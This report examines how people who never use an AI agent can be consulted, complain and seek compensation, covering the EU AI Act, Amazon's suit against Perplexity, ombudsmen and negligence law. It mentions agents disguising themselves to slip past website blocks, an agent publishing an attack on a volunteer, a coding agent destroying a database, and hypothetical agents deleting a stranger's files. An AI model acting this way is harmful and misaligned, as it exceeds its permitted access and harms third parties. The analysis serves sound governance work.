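| A single action | The person whom the action would affect | Whether the facts are right and whether the action should go ahead | The deployer or the organisation receiving the request, before the action takes effect |

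Consulting people about a model has the widest effect, because a limit trained into the model can carry over to thousands of products. People can usefully discuss whether an agent should ever claim to have witnessed something, even if they don't know which websites it will visit. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. This shows that a developer can train a model on public views. But the participants were considering how a chatbot should answer its users, not what an agent may do to people who don't use it. They also all lived in one country, and the company remained free to ignore them.

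The drawback of this level is that it is vague. Almost everybody will agree that an agent should not harm third parties, but that doesn't settle whether it may file a noise complaint based on one irritable sentence.

A deployment in one sector is specific enough for people to contribute knowledge that the company lacks. A city clerk could explain that a complaint about late music automatically suspends a licence, which the agent's designers may not have known. Deployments at this level are the most similar to a mine, and the methods of environmental law are most likely to work here. This is also a natural point for a binding decision, because the city can refuse access.

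When consultation is about a single action, the affected person knows the most but has the least time to respond. Ben, whose seat on a shared booking an agent cancelled, could have prevented the mistake by answering one text message from the airline. If the airline also held his seat until he replied, he would have something close to a right of consent.

The deployer or the airline can ask affected people first only if it can identify and reach them, the action can wait, and the warning does no harm. Such warnings often do harm. Marta might put pressure on Tom if she heard of his complaint before the city did, and the police cannot ask suspects to comment on a tip about them. In such cases, the organisation that receives the form can hear from the affected person instead. The city could accept the complaint at once and still ask Marta for her side before suspending her licence. This would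 protect her equally well if Tom wrote the complaint himself.

### What the law asks for now

The European Union's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

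Before first using such a system, the deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use it. It must also identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. It must describe how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The deployer can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, and must update the information if it thinks something has changed.

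Article 27 does not oblige the deployer to ask affected people what they think. According to *Recital 96*, part of the Act's non-binding preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". In Metcalf and colleagues' terms, the assessment connects the deployer and the regulator but leaves out the public. The public may still see some of it, because the Act requires public authorities to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, though part of that database is not public.

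Article 27 does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses that Article 27 covers, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for some systems, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups. EDRi and its partners also warn that a system already on the market before December 2027 may escape the full obligations unless someone substantially modifies it, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

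The amendments, which the European Union published on 24 July 2026, also let deployers refer to the assessment that data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data, wherever it covers the same ground. EDRi and its partners accept that this could avoid duplication, but they worry that deployers will point to the data protection assessment and skip the rest, although such assessments tend to concentrate on data security. The General Data Protection Regulation has the firmer wording on consultation. It requires organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". A conscientious deployer could therefore end up consulting people because of the older law.

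The company with the form-filing agent would probably not have to make an assessment under Article 27. It isn't a public body, and passing a resident's complaint to the city is not one of the high-risk uses. The city might have to make an assessment if it used AI itself, for example to decide who qualifies for a benefit.

Canada has had a working system for longer. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is an online questionnaire about the system, the decision and the safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human making the final decision. Departments must publish the results.

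The Canadian questionnaire asks whether the department consulted people outside government, and a department that did so scores higher on safeguards. But the directive does not require it to consult the people the system will affect. Metcalf and colleagues describe the Canadian assessment as a self-assessment tool and count it among the limited versions of impact assessment. Because the answers are published, a lawyer or journalist can check them. The directive covers only the government's own decisions, however, so it does not apply to a private company's agent.

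There is little evidence on how consultation works in practice. Article 27 does not apply yet, so nobody knows how deployers will behave under it, and Canada's published forms record that a consultation took place but not whether it changed the system. Research on environmental consultation is still the best guide to what these assessments might achieve.

### Saying no to agents

People who have had no chance to comment on an agent may still be able to refuse it access. The oldest way to do this online is robots.txt, a small file listing the pages on a website that automated programs should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Most data-collecting programs respect the file, according to Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, but some early AI agents ignored it and disguised the signs that websites use to recognise software. Newer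 agents can work through a browser where the user is already logged in, and the website may then be unable to tell the agent from the user.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that includes an AI agent able to shop on a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent's requests. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

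On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there. The judge thought the customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on about the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 17 March 2026).

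The appeals court then threw out the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the judges held that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

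Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September.

The ruling leaves websites with other ways to refuse agents. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws, so claims based on contract remain open. Cooley also notes that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, could lead to a different result. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that relies on contract law. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying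 that unauthorised agents breach the conditions those users had accepted as Amazon customers.

Amazon can keep an AI agent off its site even if it loses in court, because it owns the site, has a contract with every customer, and can pay engineers to detect agents and lawyers to pursue their makers.

Individuals have limited power to refuse contact. Americans can put their number on the national Do Not Call registry, which covers sales calls, and the US communications regulator ruled in 2024 that calls with AI-generated voices generally need the recipient's prior consent. People can unsubscribe from marketing emails, and in Europe they can object to direct marketing that uses their personal data. But these rules deal mostly with advertising and automated calls. If a stranger's agent sends a scientist a list of questions without selling anything, the scientist can only block that sender, which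 doesn't stop other agents from writing.

Trespass law isn't much help either. Pattison and colleagues cite *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's highest court rejected Intel's claim that mass emails to tens of thousands of its employees were trespass, because the emails had not damaged or impaired its servers. If Intel could not use the doctrine against that many unwanted messages, an individual has little chance of using it against the ones they receive.

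The more serious gap is that many affected people never interact with the agent. Ben could have blocked every AI company and still lost his seat, because the agent contacted the airline rather than him. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer, was able to refuse an agent's code but had no way to stop it from publishing a blog post attacking him.

Individual refusal works better when an organisation in the middle has to enforce it. Since 2018, US law has let people freeze their credit files for free, which makes it hard for anyone to open a loan in their name. The credit bureaus block the requests, so the person need not know who is applying. An airline could offer a similar lock that requires a passenger's confirmation before any request to cancel their seat takes effect. A refusal signal tends to fail when nobody enforces it. For years, web browsers could send a "Do Not Track" message, which most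 websites ignored. California now requires many businesses to obey a newer signal that tells them not to sell the visitor's data.

There are good reasons not to give everyone a general veto. Marta should not be able to block all complaints about her café by registering an objection to agents, and a landlord should not be able to ignore a tenant's repair request because software wrote it. Pattison and colleagues argue that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent in their place, and that websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. They point out that a personal agent could give ordinary people help that the wealthy now buy from lawyers and assistants.

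Their principle also protects outsiders, because an agent exercises the user's entitlement and gains none of its own. Ana's agent therefore had no more right to cancel Ben's seat than Ana did. If Ben's seat were locked, Ana could still use an agent for her own seat.

### Consultation for show

A company could ask for comments on an agent it has already finished, then launch it unchanged. It might then answer complaints by citing the consultation, which would leave affected people worse off than if it had never asked. Selbst's account of how companies handle such duties suggests that this is likely where the law requires little more than a document.

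The best reply is to decide beforehand what the comments can change. In the studies of environmental decisions, participants' power over the result mattered more than how many interests were represented. The city could let a panel of traders, residents and clerks choose which complaint forms agents may file in the first year, and commit to following its choice. If the company has already decided everything, it should send people a notice and not call it a consultation.

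Records also help, even if the company was insincere. Once it has published a forecast of one false complaint in 200, a reporter can compare that with the actual rate. Metcalf and colleagues recommend giving the public a right to see assessments and the information needed to compare a developer's claims with the system's real performance. They also want better access for researchers and a way for the public to put its views to the bodies that write technical standards. Public input on standards is the weakest of these safeguards, since standards meetings favour organisations that can pay people to attend. These measures don't fully answer the objection, because somebody outside the company still needs the power to reject a bad assessment.

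### Speaking for people nobody can name

An agent that can send email might affect anyone with an address, and no panel can represent them all. This is a largely valid objection to consultation on general agents. A developer's claim to have consulted "the affected community" of such a product would make no sense.

Consultation is more practical for particular uses of an agent, because representatives only need to share a situation with the people affected and don't have to know who those people will be. A traveller who has lost a seat on a shared booking can speak usefully about the next such traveller. Existing organisations can provide some of this representation. In Germany, elected works councils have to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor its staff, and this also covers employees who join years later. Freelancers and people who get one unwanted message have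 no such body, so the organisers would have to find some of them and pay them for their time.

Metcalf and colleagues offer a different answer, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey. A public often forms only when a problem brings people together, so nobody can list all the participants in advance. On this view, a single consultation before launch is bound to miss people, and the organiser should be ready to reopen it. For instance, if inspectors dismiss ten complaints from the same agent in a month, the city could suspend that form and invite the ten business owners to discuss what should change. The owners would know far more about the agent's mistakes than any panel the company could have assembled before launch, but each would already have suffered from one.

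## Where can an affected person complain without going to court?

The city has suspended outdoor seating at Marta's café because an AI agent she never used reported that she plays music after midnight. She wants the tables back before the weekend, but a lawsuit could take months and cost more than she has lost. She needs someone who can read the complaint, see that the café closes at ten and lift the suspension.

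### What a complaint route needs

Someone must be required to receive Marta's complaint, or it may sit unread in an inbox meant for customers. That person needs access to the record, which here means the form the agent filed and the instruction Tom gave it. They also need the power to correct the mistake, including by reinstating her licence. They must have a deadline too, because if the city doesn't clear her name until November, she will already have lost the summer.

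The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a fuller standard but do not bind companies. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for complaint routes outside the courts. The last applies only to routes that companies help to run. The table applies the criteria to Ben's cancelled seat.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it could mean for Ben |
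|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the process, and neither side can interfere with it | The team that runs the agent does not decide his complaint |
| Accessible | The people it is for know about it and get help with barriers such as language or cost | The complaint form works without an account |
| Predictable | A known procedure, a rough time for each stage and clear types of outcome | He knows when he will get an answer and that the company can rebook him |
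| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need to take part fairly | He can see the command that cancelled his seat |
| Transparent | The parties hear about progress, and the public learns how well the process works | The company publishes how many non-customers complained and what they received |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect internationally recognised human rights | A disabled passenger gets a seat he can use |
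| A source of continuous learning | The organisation uses complaints to prevent new ones | Several similar complaints lead to a check before any shared booking is cancelled |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults the intended users on the design and seeks agreed solutions | Travellers help to design the form |

These criteria mostly concern how an organisation handles a complaint. A complaints desk that answered everyone politely and on time could do well on most of them, even if it never gave anyone a seat back. A 2017 United Nations report notes that the Principles do not explain what counts as an effective remedy.

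### Complaining to the company

Under Principle 29, companies should give anyone their business may harm a way to complain. People do not have to be customers, allege a human rights abuse or try another route first. According to the commentary, this also helps the company, which can fix problems before they grow and spot patterns in the complaints.

Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, found it unclear whether company complaint systems specifically for AI exist or work. The most visible channels are meant for other people or other problems. Feedback buttons appear only to people using the product. Developers commonly accept security reports from strangers, but only about software vulnerabilities. OpenAI has a privacy form that people without an account can use to ask for their personal data to be removed from ChatGPT's answers. This could help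 someone about whom the model makes false claims, but not someone whose seat was cancelled.

The deployer's complaint channel matters more to Ben than the developer's. The developer may be able to suspend the travel company's access to its model, but only the travel company or the airline can rebook him. If the travel company's complaint form requires a customer login, he cannot use it, even though someone at the company could fix his problem in minutes.

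Pi and Proctor think companies have little incentive to run good complaint systems without pressure from regulators or a threat to their reputation. Non-users can exert even less pressure than customers because they have no business to take elsewhere. Organizations may also refuse to believe a complaint. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, one of the charity's vice-presidents publicly accused her of lying. The vice-president withdrew the accusation only after other users objected.

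In Europe, data protection law gives people who do not use an AI agent a stronger basis for complaint. Under the GDPR, people can ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and have inaccurate data corrected, whether or not they are customers. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, they can complain to a data protection authority for free.

This could help Marta, because the record contains a false statement about her. It would help Ben less, because the entry saying that his seat is cancelled is accurate and he has nothing to correct, though he could find out when the cancellation happened. A month is also a long time for either of them to wait.

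Data protection authorities have real power over organisations within their jurisdiction. Pi and Proctor describe how Finnish police used Clearview AI's facial recognition to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse without proper privacy safeguards. Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered that the victims be told and their data erased. The victims had never used the software, and they obtained a correction without suing. However, the case began when the police reported their own breach, not when a victim complained.

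### Complaining to a market surveillance authority

The EU's AI Act also lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority that enforces it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). The complainant does not need to have an account or a contract, or to have suffered an injury.

Ben would first have to find the right authority. The EU's AI Office handles AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities handle the rest, along with several exceptions, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model would therefore normally fall to the AI Office, and one that a travel company builds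 on a rented model to a national authority, but Ben can't tell which kind cancelled his seat.

The AI Office has an online form for complaints within its remit. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must give their name and contact details, the country of the incident and a detailed description of the suspected breach. They get a reference number, and the office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to another authority. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that complainants need no professional connection to the AI company, so affected individuals can use the form.

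National complaint routes were less ready. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found contact points on the Commission's list for only eight of the EU's 27 countries, and three of those were provisional.

The bigger problem is that Ben has to allege a breach of the AI Act, which has no general rule against cancelling the wrong person's seat. Someone approached by an agent posing as a human might have better grounds, because developers must design such systems to disclose that they are AI. The form also excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents. The AI Office has a separate channel for those, but only companies that build products on another developer's model can use it, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

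Even a valid complaint may do little for the person who makes it. Authorities must take complaints into account when they supervise the market, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a decision and gives complainants no right to see the company's records or receive compensation. If hundreds of travellers complained, an authority might make the company change its agent, which would protect later passengers but come too late to get Ben to the wedding.

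The European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the Act's preamble, describes Article 85 as adding to the remedies that EU and national law already provide. This approach is reasonable for a job applicant who suspects discrimination, since discrimination law covers decisions made by AI as well as by human managers. It offers less to people whose loss fits no existing complaint procedure.

### Asking for an explanation

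BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that a right to complain is ineffective unless people have information they can act on. Article 86 of the AI Act is supposed to provide some of that information.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system on the Act's main high-risk list, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

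Someone refused a public benefit could meet these conditions. Ben could not, because booking flights is not on the list. Marta probably could not either, because the form-filling agent is also not a high-risk system.

Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the high-risk category, and the rules that define that category do not apply until December 2027, so few people are likely to benefit from it before then.

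It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, describes it as standing in the shadow of the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been refused a phone contract after an algorithm judged her a poor financial risk. The company would not explain its reasoning, partly to protect trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice held that it had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her.

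The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions that software makes alone. Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on the software's output, which is how many offices use AI. Neither right reverses a decision. BEUC wants people to be able to ask for an explanation and then use it in an Article 85 complaint. It also wants deployers that refuse to explain to give reasons within a short, fixed time.

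### A benefits claimant in North Carolina

An affected person might expect to do better against a government than against a company, because public agencies usually have an appeals process. *Between Niti and Nyaya* tested this for North Carolina's own use of AI. It draws on 49 governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, before or after it published a plan for AI in July 2026.

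As of 8 September, the researchers found no document in effect that gave a benefits claimant an AI-specific right to notice, challenge or correction. Under one document, agencies "shall provide notice" to people whom their use of AI may affect, but the document also states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency doesn't send the notice, its superiors can object, but the claimant cannot compel the agency to send it.

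The July plan recommends adding a public feedback system by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027, and staff to handle concerns about AI by the end of 2027. These recommendations are advisory. The feedback system would measure public opinion and help agencies improve their tools, but it would not decide whether a particular family should get its benefits back.

The claimant still has the ordinary rights to read her case file, ask for a county hearing and then a state hearing, and finally go to court. These are enough for many mistakes. If the agency has counted her income twice, the hearing officer can correct the figure whether a clerk or a program calculated it. These rights help less when the software caused the mistake and the file does not show that. According to the study, a claimant who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to ask about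 it.

The interviews help explain why the state built oversight for officials before a complaint route for residents. The governor could order agencies to list their AI systems, but a right to sue had to come from the legislature, where two relevant bills had been stuck in committee since 2025. A complaints office with real authority would also need staff, and one council member said that the strategic roadmap makes recommendations but mandates come from the budget.

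The finding is based on a fixed set of documents from one state, and the researchers may have missed a provision elsewhere. It could also become outdated if agencies turn the recommendations into binding rules.

### What usually happens after an AI harm

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied how organisations and other people responded to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI controversies. They identified 671 incidents that had led to concrete action, such as a refund or a redesign, and used a random 200 of these to define ten types of response with four aims: acknowledging harm, attributing responsibility, providing a remedy and reforming the system. A language model then coded all 1,060 incidents. In a sample that humans also coded, the model matched their coding for 87% of the actions and 79% of the parties taking them.

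Some form of acknowledgement followed 54% of the incidents, and 47% led to an investigation or a lawsuit. Reform followed 28%, and only 15% led to a remedy. Remedies include fines as well as payments to the people harmed. The most common response was a public statement by the party responsible, which might be a denial. Compensation appeared in 65 incidents, about 6%.

Affected non-users started lawsuits in 27 incidents and took part in public protest in about six. The coding did not show them starting any other type of response, such as an investigation, a redesign or a change of policy. Affected users responded in similar ways but started more lawsuits. Xiao and colleagues conclude that affected communities help expose harm but have little influence over what happens next.

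The data do not show how often a complaint succeeds. If the travel company had rebooked Ben that afternoon, no newspaper would have reported it and the incident would not be in the collection. The coding also records who started each response, so a non-user who received a payment would not appear in the non-users' figures. The small numbers are also unreliable because the model often misidentified the parties.

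One payment in the collection did reach people who had not chosen the system. In 2015, a US consumer regulator used an order, without a court ruling, to obtain $10.5 million in relief from two related background-check companies over inaccurate reports that employers had used to vet job applicants.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of an organisation responsible for an AI system. It groups the organisations' resistance into six tactics: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to challenge the system, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and delaying or making limited concessions. These were prominent disputes, so the pattern may not hold for disputes over small refunds. But the paper's advice that complainants check whether an organisation has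 done what it promised applies to small cases too.

### What older complaint bodies achieve

The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993 for people who believe that a project the Bank finances is harming them. Like Ben, they have no contract with the organization they are complaining about. At least two people must complain together. The Panel can examine the Bank's files and interview its staff, but it only checks whether the Bank followed its own policies and cannot order anyone to pay.

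In its first three decades, the World Bank's Inspection Panel received more than 150 complaints and fully investigated about a quarter of them. The first complaint, in 1994, led the Bank to withdraw from a planned dam in Nepal. In 2015, the Bank cancelled a road project in Uganda after residents reported that construction workers had sexually abused local girls. The number of investigations doesn't show how many complainants received a remedy, because the Panel only reports its findings and the Bank decides how to respond.

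The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has had an ombudsman since 1999. The ombudsman can mediate between a community and a company or investigate the IFC itself. It took on roughly 200 complaints in its first two decades. In one case in Nicaragua, former sugar workers with kidney disease obtained food aid and better medical care through mediation.

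Whether the ombudsman's investigations lead to a remedy depends on the IFC's willingness to act. In 2013 the ombudsman's independent investigation found serious failings in how the IFC had handled the effects of a coal power station in Gujarat, India, on local fishing communities. The IFC rejected much of the criticism, and the complaint did not lead to a remedy. Some of the people affected later sued the IFC in the United States.

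The EU's Digital Services Act offers a closer comparison for large numbers of small disputes. Anyone can report illegal content to an online platform. If the platform rejects the report, the person can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users whose posts or accounts the platform has removed can do the same. The procedure costs the complainant little or nothing and should normally take no more than 90 days, but the platform does not have to follow the body's decision.

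Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received almost 10,000 disputes in its first year or so. About a third were eligible, and it issued more than 1,500 decisions. Over three quarters of the decisions went against the platform, partly because the centre rules for the user by default when a platform does not supply the disputed content. The European Commission reported that the certified bodies together reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed.

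These figures suggest that an outside reviewer can find many mistakes that a company's own process has missed. They do not show how many people got a remedy, because a platform may refuse to restore a post after losing. People who appeal also tend to have stronger cases than people who don't, so the figures are a poor guide to how many of a platform's decisions are wrong overall.

### Cheap and quick, but weak

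The case for giving someone in Ben's position a complaint route is mostly practical. He has lost the price of a seat, and a lawyer could cost several times that. Pi and Proctor cite European surveys in which some consumers were reluctant to sue however much money they had lost. A complaint desk with access to the booking could also act before the flight leaves, which a court is unlikely to do.

A complaint body can see patterns that one person cannot. In a US case that Pi and Proctor describe, a tutoring company's hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, though each rejection looked unremarkable on its own. One applicant grew suspicious, applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The US agency that handles job discrimination complaints took up the matter and sued, and the company agreed to pay $365,000.

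Lack of independence is a serious weakness of these complaint routes. The UN Principles state that a company cannot legitimately decide a complaint against it on its own, so its complaints desk should seek agreement and refer unresolved disputes to an independent third party. Outside bodies have their own incentives. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms pay most of the fees but users choose which body to approach, so a body that often sided with platforms might attract fewer cases.

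The other weakness is that many of these bodies cannot make anyone pay, though a complaints body outside court can be given that power. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for complainants and can award compensation, and its decision binds the firm if the complainant accepts it. But it mainly serves customers of financial firms, so a body for AI agents with the same powers would help Ben only if it also accepted complaints from non-customers.

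The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed an AI ombudsman that would help people with complaints and direct them to the right regulator. Pi and Proctor describe two ways to create one. Existing ombudsmen could hire AI experts, or governments could set up a specialist body. Existing ombudsmen would know more about problems such as cancelled seats and suspended licences, but a specialist body would be easier to find for people who don't know which industry's rules apply, and it could pass their complaints on.

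An ombudsman cannot collect from a deployer it cannot identify or reach. Pi and colleagues note that Clearview AI has not complied with European data protection fines, and that authorities struggle to enforce them because the company has no offices or assets in the EU. A person running an agent anonymously from home would be even harder to pursue.

A complaint route also has to protect people from false complaints. Marta lost her tables because an agent could use the city's noise form, which was free, quick and open to everyone. Before an ombudsman or a company reverses an agent's action, it should check the record and, where time allows, hear from anyone else the reversal would affect. In Ben's case, the airline might already have sold his seat to someone else.

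## Who can be held liable to someone who never used the agent?

Nadia belongs to a local history society that keeps its material in a shared online folder. She has stored the only recordings of her late grandmother's childhood stories there, along with the research notes for a book that a publisher is paying her to write. Omar, a member she has never met, tells an AI agent to tidy his files. The agent can open the shared folder through his account. It mistakes Nadia's files for duplicates, deletes them and empties the bin. When she complains, she gets an apology, but nobody has a backup.

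To get compensation, Nadia could sue the software company that built and runs the agent, the developer of the AI model inside it, or Omar. She cannot sue the agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of more than 20 lawyers, points out that agents are not human or legal persons. A company also cannot avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

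Like Ben, Nadia has no contract with the companies she might sue, so she has to rely on *tort*, the law under which a court can order payment for civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

### Negligence, from duty to foreseeable harm

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. Nadia must prove that the defendant owed her this duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her a loss that was not too remote.

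An injured person could once lose a negligence claim because they had no contract with the defendant. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected an injured mail-coach driver's claim because the man who had agreed to maintain the coach had made that agreement with somebody else. Courts in New York (*MacPherson v. Buick*, 1916) and Britain (*Donoghue v. Stevenson*, 1932) later abandoned this rule for manufacturers, who now owe a duty of care to people they can foresee injuring. A company whose agent can delete items from shared folders can easily foresee that some of those items will belong to people other than the user. The duty is clearest for personal injury and property damage, and courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as property.

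Next, Nadia must show what a careful defendant would have done differently. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which it is careless to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose one tidying job in 10,000 permanently deletes somebody else's files, at an average loss of $2,000. The expected harm is 20 cents per job. A prompt listing the files that belong to other people might take the user five seconds, worth 5 cents at $36 an hour. If the prompt prevented most of these losses, the company should have included it. Courts rarely have such tidy figures, but lawyers argue about precautions in much the same way.

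A claim against Omar is less likely to succeed. His instruction was vague, but people buy such an agent so that they don't have to supervise it, and he may have had no reason to think it would touch files that weren't his. The model developer's liability is harder to judge. IMDA observes that model developers have the most influence over an agent's underlying behaviour but know little about how others will use it, while companies further down the chain know how it will be used but have less influence over the model.

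A claimant can prove carelessness without examining the model's inner workings. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who compares the problem to an autonomous car running a red light, where a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone. Judges have reasoned this way since *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Nadia could argue that a tidying program doesn't normally destroy a stranger's recordings if its makers have been careful. The company would reply that even careful makers can't prevent every error by an AI model.

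Proving causation means showing that the files would have survived if the defendant had taken care. If the missing precaution is a confirmation prompt, the company can argue that Omar would have clicked "yes" without reading it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares such problems to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have cured the patient. Courts in some American states, for example, deal with that uncertainty by compensating patients for the lost chance of recovery.

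The facts may also be hard to reconstruct. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent dividing a task among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily retrace the decisions (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). IMDA adds that even where records exist, cost, time and trade secrecy can prevent a claimant from establishing what happened.

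### Did anyone need to foresee this particular mistake?

A defendant in negligence is generally liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that this rule is hard to apply to agents because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce from a new input, and a user who gives a loose instruction cannot predict the sequence of steps the agent will take. For example, the software company could truthfully say that nobody expected its agent to mistake a recording of a grandmother's voice for a duplicate file.

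How much this matters depends on how precisely a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps by an open manhole, and a boy was badly burned when one fell in and exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough for liability. On the same reasoning, Nadia need only show that the company could foresee an agent deleting the wrong files. Lior has argued that AI systems' failures to do what people intend are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't settle how to divide blame among the user, deployer and developer.

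A record of earlier incidents makes the general description much easier to defend. A company might have called such a deletion far-fetched before a coding agent destroyed the PocketOS database, but now that newspapers around the world have reported it, a company selling an agent with permission to delete files would struggle to say so. Complaints have the same effect on a smaller scale. If three people had already written to the company to say that its agent emptied bins it should have left alone, their letters would be more useful to Nadia's lawyer than an expert on neural networks.

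Companies may respond by avoiding complaints and keeping few records. This is a poor defence, because negligence also covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered. But the claimant then has to prove what the company should have known, which is harder than producing a complaint letter that the company received.

IMDA's working group could not agree on a solution for the rarer case where everyone in the chain had put the relevant safeguards in place and the agent still did something no one anticipated. Under negligence law, Nadia would normally bear that loss.

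### Is the agent an employee, a contractor or a dog?

If a human assistant at the software company had deleted the files, Nadia could have relied on *vicarious liability*, which makes one party liable for a wrong done by another who acts for it. She would have had to prove that the assistant was careless, worked for the company and was doing that work at the time, but not that the company had trained or supervised the assistant badly.

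This rule does not cover AI agents, because they are not agents in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes agency as a consensual relationship in which one person acts for another and under that person's control. Software is not a person and cannot consent. It also owes nobody a duty of care, so it commits no wrong for which an employer could be liable. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so Nadia must prove that one of those people was at fault.

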